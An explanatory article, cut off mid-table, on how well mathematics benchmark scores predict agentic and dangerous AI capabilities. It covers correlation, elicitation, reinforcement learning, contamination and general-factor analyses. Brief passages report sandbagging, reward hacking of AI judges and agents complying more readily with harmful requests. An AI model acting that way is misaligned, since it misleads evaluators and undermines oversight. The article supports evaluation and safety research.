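# How well mathematical ability predicts agentic and dangerous capabilities in AI models

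## What is being predicted, and from what

Mathematics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are among the most widely quoted measures of what an AI model can do. Many readers take a high score as a sign that the model reasons well, and so can probably also plan a project, run a computer unaided for hours, or break into a protected network. They are using the score as a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a harder one. How good a proxy it is depends partly on evidence and partly on what people mean by "predict", a word that covers at least four different claims.

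### What a mathematics benchmark contains

School word problems are at the easy end of the range. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Only the final number counts towards the score. In one example from the paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, and the task is to find how many are left. The correct answer is 14 (36 minus 22), but the printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number of sodas drunk and gets 11. A model that answered correctly would be marked wrong if it were scored against that solution. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems contain such errors.

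Competition problems are much harder and just as easy to mark. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students three hours for 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). An invented question in that style, easier than most real ones, is to find the last three digits of 7 to the power 2026. The last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, and 2026 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 20, so the answer is the last three digits of 7⁶ = 117,649, which are 649.

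The best AIME students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they write proofs for six questions over two days. One 2025 question asked for every k for which the average of the k-th powers of the numbers in every row of Pascal's triangle is a whole number. The answer is every even k, which can be guessed from a few small rows, but full marks require a proof that covers all rows. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experienced olympiad contestants mark AI-written proofs out of seven. Models often asserted that a pattern from small cases held in general, an error that does little harm when only the final number is graded. One model correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave 2 as its final answer, which Petrov and colleagues attribute to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

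Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, designed its FrontierMath problems to be marked without humans. They range from undergraduate level to a research-level "Tier 4", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. However abstract the question, the answer must be a single exact number, so nobody has to check a proof, as a problem-writer explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can run Python code as it works, and it submits its answer as a short program for automatic checking. *First Proof* (2026), a rival set of research problems, points out that problems of this form also suit training, because a developer can reward a model for each right answer. Expert authorship does not guarantee a correct answer key. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected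 135 FrontierMath problems and dropped another 12, together 42% of the set, which left 338.

All these items are closed problems. The statement is complete at the start and doesn't change while the model works, and someone already knows the answer. The newest tests don't require a known answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof even if no human has found it before.

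### Agentic and dangerous capabilities

Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by acting in an environment, using tools and correcting errors. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives debugging a complex system as its typical long task, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. It does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

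An agentic task has a state, the condition of the environment at a given moment, which the model's own actions change. Some of these changes can't be undone, whereas a mathematician can discard a mistaken step in a proof and resume from the step before it. Suppose a model has to move a company's customer records to a new database. If it deletes the old copy at step 40 and finds at step 60 that the new one lacks a column, better reasoning from then on won't recover the missing data.

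In practice, the boundary is less clear. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), classes FrontierMath as "stateful", alongside software and hacking tasks, because the model had tools and an environment that persisted between turns. In Epoch AI's own set-up, the Python tool keeps nothing between calls. In both set-ups, the model's actions cannot alter the maths problem itself, though the model can lose its notes.

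A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if misused or misdirected. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence (finding weaknesses in systems, exploiting them and evading detection), persuasion, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. Because long-horizon planning is on the list, agentic and dangerous capabilities overlap. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several of the nine, but a human user can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. A model could therefore be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it is weak at much of the list. Some of the nine are also very different from anything in a mathematics exam. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as the use of communication to change someone's beliefs,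 which no AIME question requires.

### Four meanings of "predicts"

The claim that mathematical ability predicts hacking ability may describe a correlation across models, in which the models available today with high mathematics scores also tend to have high hacking scores. It may instead describe a shared trend, in which both scores rise from year to year. A shared trend is weak evidence, since almost everything about AI models has risen in recent years, including the number of people who use them.

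Transfer is a stronger, causal claim that training a model on mathematics makes it better at hacking. An early warning requires a lead, which is a claim about timing. Mathematics scores must cross some threshold before hacking ability reaches a worrying level, and early enough for people to act.

Mathematics scores can correlate with computer-task scores across models even when training on mathematics does not improve performance on computer tasks. For example, three developers with small, medium and large budgets might each pay for two separate training programmes, one of mathematics problems and one of computer tasks. Their models score 30, 60 and 90 on mathematics and 10, 30 and 50 on computer tasks, so they rank in the same order on both tests. The medium developer then doubles its mathematics programme and leaves the other unchanged. Its mathematics score rises from 60 to 85, but its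 computer score stays at 30, whereas the earlier pattern would have predicted about 47. The scores had risen together because larger budgets paid for more of both kinds of training, and that pattern failed when one developer expanded only its mathematics training.

Even a perfect correlation between mathematics scores and an agentic or dangerous capability does not guarantee advance warning, because both could improve sharply in the same model release.

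### Rank correlation, with five invented models

The most important measure of correlation here is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and the sum is over all models.

| Model | Mathematics score | Mathematics rank | Long-task score | Long-task rank | d² |
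|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 61 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 85 | 3 | 55 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. It depends only on the order of the scores, so B could score 99 on long tasks without changing it. With only five models, two unrelated tests would reach 0.7 or more by chance in 14 of the 120 possible orderings, about 12% of the time.

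Without D and E, the three strong models rank 1, 2, 3 in mathematics and 3, 1, 2 on long tasks, and the correlation falls to -0.5. Most of the original agreement came from D and E being weak at both. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it matters because people choosing or regulating frontier models are usually comparing strong models, such as A and B, with each other.

When scores on many benchmarks correlate, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, may account for much of the variation among models. Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its measure of general capability, by fitting such a dimension to scores on many benchmarks.

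### Time horizon, saturation and elicitation

For long tasks, evaluators often report a time horizon instead of a percentage. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as logistic in the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β), where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success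 rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks near the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best model by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, call the result R, and compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. By this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends on a judgement call, because the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Scores of 96% and 93% on 1,000 questions give an index of 0.76, which counts as high saturation, but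 the index would be almost 0 if all 1,000 questions were counted. Akhtar and colleagues report that counting every question leaves the ordering of benchmarks much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92) but keeps only 18% of them in the same band. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Tests of long tasks saturate too. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

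Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and computing budget that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it), and poor elicitation can make performance fall short of competence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists settings that evaluators should disclose, including the model's thinking effort, its access to tools and its scaffolding (the extra software around it). The budget alone can change a score. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and about 4 hours with 50 million. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets raised scores on both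 FrontierMath and hacking tasks, though their FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. A gap between a mathematics score obtained with a large budget and a hacking score obtained with a small one may therefore come from the test set-up rather than the model.

### What a model can do and what it will do

A model's behaviour depends on both its ability and its propensities, which are its tendencies to act in certain ways. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two need different mathematics, because more ability never lowers the chance of success on a task, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, suppose a model can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, $15, but a reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious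 one takes the $10, though both may be good at arithmetic. Measuring ability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than measuring either alone, although the propensities tested were mild, such as a preference for red over blue.

For dangerous capabilities, the relevant propensity is willingness to do harm, whether on request or unprompted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that judging how likely a capability is to cause harm requires assessing this willingness. A mathematics score contains almost no information about it. Willingness also distorts comparisons between tests, because a model has little reason to refuse an AIME question, while developers train models to refuse many requests to attack a computer. A model that can solve 80 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of them at random will score about 40,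 the same as a willing model that can solve only 40. Some models also perform below their ability on tests, possibly to avoid restrictions, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging. Willingness can also change while the underlying model stays the same. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots.

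## Why mathematics became the headline test of reasoning

Mathematics became the standard test of reasoning partly because early language models were so bad at it. In 2021, making models larger was enough to improve their scores on most written tests, but mathematics was a clear exception. Researchers published two benchmarks that year to measure this weakness, and developers have been raising mathematics scores ever since.

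### The scores from 2021 to 2025

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, including the AIME. The models they tested solved 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems. They estimated that, if the trend between model size and accuracy continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 175 billion, or roughly 10¹¹. Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K.

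Methods changed, which neither estimate had allowed for. Cobbe and colleagues themselves had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the one most likely to be right. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger and brought the best GSM8K score to 55%.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that a model could slightly beat that score without extra training if its prompt included eight worked examples with step-by-step solutions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The extra computing time didn't explain the gain, because a model that printed a row of dots before its answer did about as badly as one that answered directly. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

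By September 2024 top models had saturated both GSM8K and MATH. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and reported its scores on the 2024 AIME instead. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% by taking a consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000 answers. OpenAI's statement that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States depends on the 93% figure, although a student hands in only one answer per question.

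Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar AIME score, 77.9%, and published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal results on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires full proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives both a score of 35 out of 42 (83.33%) and notes that expert raters judged the first five of that year's six problems unusually easy.

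Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when every model scored under 2%, according to the firm Digital Applied (2026). That figure and all the other scores from before 2025 don't measure what current models can do.

### Why mathematics suited the people running the tests

The most practical reason is that answers can be marked automatically. In MATH, the model puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the answer key, counting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Nobody has to judge the answer, as they would with an essay or a business plan.

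This also makes the tests cheap. A developer needs only the questions, the answer key and some computing time, so it can test a model repeatedly during training. DeepSeek tracked AIME accuracy throughout its training run. Tests of long computer tasks cost more because they need working environments for the model to act in, and usually skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison. Proof-based contests are also expensive, because experts have to read every proof.

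Mathematics problems are also graded by difficulty, with human results for comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled each MATH problem from 1 to 5 and gave 20 of them to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18. Six people allow only a rough comparison, but few other fields have even that much human data. On Epoch AI's 10-point scale for high-school contests, AIME problems fall between 2 and 6 and IMO problems between 7 and 9, so an outsider can see how much harder the problems become when a model moves from the AIME to the IMO.

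Comparing a model with humans is misleading when the model works under different rules. One 2025 AIME problem is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, no model had solved it by reasoning alone. The problem is easy with a few lines of Python, so Epoch AI advises readers to disregard AIME scores obtained with coding tools.

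Contests supply new problems every year, and a model whose training ended before the exam can't have memorised the answers. But contests are short. Each question on the 15-question AIME is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of 5 or 10 points between two models may be due to luck on one or two problems.

Finally, mathematics has prestige. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture linked to how often prime numbers occur, and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues saw mathematics more practically, as a testbed for problem-solving, which they defined as analysing a problem, picking good heuristics from many possibilities and chaining them together. Much of what a software engineer or a hacker does would also fit that definition, which is the main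 reason people read mathematics scores as evidence about other work.

### How reinforcement learning with checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI described o1's training in these terms but gave few details. DeepSeek published the steps it used for R1-Zero, the experimental model behind its 77.9%:

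1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward if they match. (For coding problems, it runs the code against test cases.) A further reward depends on the format. The reasoning earns nothing for being sound.
3. The program compares the attempts with each other. It subtracts the average reward of the group from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a number called the advantage.
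4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.
5. The process repeats with new questions.

Suppose the model gets 4 of its 16 attempts right, and that a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be nearly 4, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If all 16 were right or all were wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. Training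 therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and mathematics has problems at every level of difficulty.

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The total was about 5.3 million attempts, too many for people to mark. DeepSeek also decided against using another AI model as the judge, because a model trained this way tends to find wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is much harder to do with an answer key.

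The AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The model's responses also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek had not supplied examples of any of this. Training reinforced these habits because they produced more right answers.

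### From test to training target

Because a program can check the answers, mathematics was convenient to train on as well as to test. Developers had trained models for mathematics tests before they turned to reinforcement learning. GSM8K and MATH each came with about 7,500 training problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on a large collection of exercises let a small model match one 130 times its size. Reinforcement learning went much further because the model could generate its own practice in enormous quantities, without people writing out solutions.

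Training a model directly on mathematics changes what its score means. GPT-3 learned mostly from general text, so its poor result on MATH in 2021 reflected how much mathematical reasoning it had picked up from that text. A high score would have suggested broad ability, because nobody had trained it specifically for the test. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold within one training run through direct practice on problems with checkable answers. That increase does not show that the model's other abilities grew by a similar proportion.

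The training had uneven effects in DeepSeek's own results. R1-Zero did well in coding competitions and on graduate-level science questions, but it was limited at writing and open-domain question answering, which DeepSeek attributes to the narrow focus of the training. The coding result isn't evidence that practice in mathematics helps with programming, because the training also included coding problems. Testing whether mathematics training transfers to other skills requires controlled experiments. o1 had a similar profile. Human raters preferred an early version of it to GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics and coding, but not for some writing tasks. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, asks why the model scored only modestly on them when its AIME score was so high.

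A mathematics score is still useful, but to interpret it, a reader needs to know how much mathematics training the model had. If two models have the same AIME score, the one with less mathematics training probably got more of its score from general ability. Developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to adjust for this difference.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test problems or their solutions. MATH is vulnerable to contamination because many of its problems come from contests whose questions are on a public website. Models that can search the web can also find solutions during the test. Epoch AI found that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several agents in parallel, searched so readily that it often found published solutions to problems it was supposed to solve on its own.

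Keeping the test questions secret prevents copying, but a developer can still train on close imitations. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a large set of word problems in the style of GSM8K, generated with Python solutions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. After training on them, a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 44.6% to 68.2% on the GSM8K test. With the help of a verifier, small models got past 80%, the level for which Cobbe and colleagues had projected 10¹⁶ parameters. This is training towards the test and not contamination in the strict sense, since it needs no leaked questions. But the effect is much the same for someone using the score as a proxy, because the 24-point gain came from practising school word problems.

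New contests offer little protection against this, because next year's AIME will resemble last year's. FrontierMath offers more, because its problems are original and almost all private. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI therefore knows more about the test than its competitors do, though its access doesn't show that it trained on the problems.

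### Answer-only grading

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, though this seems to be uncommon on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which a 2022 model had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, and found that it had reached the answer by coincidence in only two.

The quality of a model's answers and the quality of its arguments can differ more on harder problems. Epoch AI reports that Grok 4 scored 88% on a combination of three short-answer contests, including the AIME, which was the best result at the time. On the 2025 IMO, where expert graders marked full proofs without knowing which model had written them, it scored 12%. Many of its responses gave only a final answer. In a second run, with a prompt that encouraged longer answers, it scored 21%, and no solution earned more than 3 points out of 7.

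Some of the gap between 88% and 21% comes from IMO problems being harder, so the gap overstates how much answer-only grading inflates a model's score. But the bare answers are what one would expect from a model that had learned mainly from rewards for final answers. Epoch AI suggests that models had done badly on hard proof problems because it was less clear how to apply reinforcement learning to these problems, since a program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language.

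Answer-only grading also hides the method. In one 2025 AIME problem, the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° about the origin, and the task is to find where the original and rotated curves meet in one quadrant. Language models typically work out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute, and solve a fourth-degree equation. A student might notice that in this case the rotation has the same effect as a reflection, so it is enough to find where the parabola meets a straight line. Both solutions get full marks, but only the student's involves an insight about the problem. That difference matters if mathematics scores are meant to reflect planning or creativity. *CrowdMath* (2026), which presents a dataset of mathematicians' online discussions, makes the same criticism of research-level benchmarks, which record whether the final answer is right but not how the work progressed.

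### The position in late 2026

Models can now solve nearly all of FrontierMath. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but had expected only 32% by the end of 2026. A benchmark this close to saturation is of limited use as a warning.

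The rise from 40% to 94% probably overstates the improvement, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the old version, so a score of 40% would have meant solving about 60% of the sound problems. A rise from 60% to 94% in nine months is still very fast.

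Harder tests have had to replace earlier ones. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven out of ten on the second batch of First Proof research problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) presents 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, that a model must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

By then AI was already solving famous open problems, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the fairly well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with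 the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step is valid. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

Results like these avoid the two weaknesses of the older benchmarks. A model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training data if nobody has published one, and Lean checks the whole argument, so a lucky final answer isn't enough. But a famous proof is a single success with no count of the failures, so it doesn't give a success rate on a fixed set of tasks as a benchmark does. In Alpöge's case, an expert also worked alongside the model. Lean makes proofs as easy to check automatically as numerical answers, so proofs can become a training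 target too.

People disagree about what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies for other abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks this is possible, but that the intelligence behind the proof might also not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, he believes, the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding.

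## The case that mathematics measures a general ability

Yudkowsky's coal-mine canary is informative only if whatever let a model prove the Riemann hypothesis also helps it with other work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world in which it would, because one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. In that world, a developer could improve a model's mathematics only by raising the underlying ability, which would make the model better at everything, including planning and hacking.

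The main historical support for this view comes from early language models, which beat specialised programs at many language tasks after being trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text.

The argument has four premises:

1. Models that score high on one kind of test tend to score high on very different kinds.
2. A single number for each model, its position on the general factor, therefore captures much of the difference between models.
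3. Mathematics scores follow that number closely. Statisticians say that mathematics "loads" on the factor.
4. Agentic tasks and tests of hazardous knowledge load on it too.

If all four are true, a mathematics score shows roughly where a model stands on the general factor, which predicts how well the model will do on agentic and hazardous tasks. The prediction doesn't require AIME questions to resemble hacking tasks.

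Psychologists have long made the same argument about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that g strongly predicts job performance across occupations. Krakauer also distinguishes the correlation between test scores from the claim that a single capacity causes it, which is much harder to establish. The correlation may be enough for comparing today's models, but it might not hold for the next ones if developers train them differently.

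### Correlations between unlike tests

Epoch AI tested the first premise on 15 benchmarks, choosing them so that every pair had at least five models in common. It sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and computed a rank correlation for each pair. The median was 0.73. For pairs in the same category it was 0.79, and for pairs in different categories 0.68. (These figures follow Epoch AI's newsletter. The version on its website gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and swaps the last two medians in one passage.)

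The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 supports the view more than the size of either number does. If mathematics were a largely separate skill, mathematics tests would correlate far more strongly with each other than with coding tests. For comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

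Krakauer found a similar pattern in a different set of eight benchmarks. All 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. The weakest correlation, 0.42, was between MATH and WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding.

A correlation based on five models is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 15 benchmarks form 105 pairs, but many pairs share the same models, so they are not 105 independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI also warns that a wide spread of release dates raises the correlations, the opposite of the effect of range restriction.

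### How principal component analysis finds one dimension

Principal component analysis is a way to summarise many correlated scores with a few numbers. Suppose several models have taken K benchmarks. The first step is to put the benchmarks on a common scale, by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the results z₁ to z_K. The analysis then looks for weights v₁ to v_K, with squares that add up to 1, that make the weighted sum

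G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K

vary as much as possible from model to model. That sum is the first principal component. Each benchmark now has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. If G has variance λ, it accounts for a share λ/K of the total.

If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance would be (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With 15 benchmarks, that is 75% if r = 0.73 but only 7% if r = 0. Any set of tests with strong positive correlations produces a large first component, whatever the reason for the correlations. The second premise therefore follows almost automatically from the first, so it adds little new support.

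When Epoch AI ran the analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured about half the variance. It was far larger than any component in random data of the same shape, and only one other component came close to exceeding what random data would produce. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are.

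All the main weights in this component were positive, and none dominated. OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME, had a weight of 0.28, and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 had 0.25. SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, had 0.23. Mathematics and practical software work therefore contribute similar amounts to the same dimension, as the third and fourth premises require.

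The highest weights in the list, though, belong to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.30), and Aider polyglot, a coding test (0.29). FrontierMath Tier 4, the most advanced mathematics test in the set, has a weight of only 0.19, perhaps because too few models could solve any of its problems for the scores to vary much. On this evidence, a mathematics score is one of several usable measures of general ability, and a science or coding score would work about as well.

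### Two decades' worth of factors in three years

Psychologists argued for decades over whether it takes one factor or several to explain human test scores. Since 2023, researchers have had much the same debate about language models' scores.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found several related factors rather than a single dominant one. The largest, comprehension, explained 33% of the variance the tests shared and correlated at 0.51 with a separate reasoning factor, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. That same year, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained around 80%, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues,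 2025).

Most later studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46 (exactly equal weights would be 1/√5, or 0.447). In people, the first component usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance.

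These percentages depend heavily on which tests and models go into the analysis, so the rise from 33% to 90% is not a trend. Krakauer's figures fall to 64% for models released since September 2024. That could be an early sign that abilities are becoming less correlated, but it comes from only four models.

Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their general factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could reason through new problems. Such a factor could still predict other scores, but it would reflect how much a model had learned in training.

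Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models. The best all-round description had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, so that a model's result on a question depends on

(general loading × general ability) + (specific loading × benchmark-specific ability) + error.

Hardy and colleagues tested this structure on answers they had held back, and it gave a right answer a higher predicted score than a wrong one 95% of the time. A general factor alone did so 90% of the time. Separate factors with no general one also reached 95%, but they described the relationships between benchmarks worst of all. A mathematics score therefore partly measures general ability and partly measures something specific to that test, and a rise in the score could come from either or both.

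Loadings also show how accurate a prediction from mathematics could be if all four premises held. A loading is the correlation between a test and the factor, and in Ilić and Gignac's study the average was 0.81. Suppose mathematics and long computer tasks each have a loading of 0.8 and are related only through the factor. Their correlation is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is close to Epoch AI's median for tests in different categories. Squaring 0.64 gives 0.41, so the mathematics score accounts for 41% of the variation in long-task scores. That is accurate enough to sort models into broad groups, but not to reliably separate two close competitors.

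### The item response model behind the ECI

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, and real benchmark data are mostly gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. Their method, which became the basis of the ECI, comes from item response theory, a branch of exam statistics that can compare students who sat different exams. It predicts each score with the formula

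expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared through a third model that has taken a test in common with each. For example, suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the easy test, and model Y scores 50% on the hard test. Model Z scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard test. By the formula, Z's capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. A score of 50% means a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so Y is 20 points more capable than X.

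Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that gave the smallest squared prediction errors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current ECI uses a Bayesian version of this fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It allows scores to scatter around the curve, most widely near 50% and less towards 0% or 100%. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

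The table applies the formula to two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks. Claude Fable 5 is an Anthropic model from June 2026 with an ECI of about 162.5, according to Epoch AI.

| Model | ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
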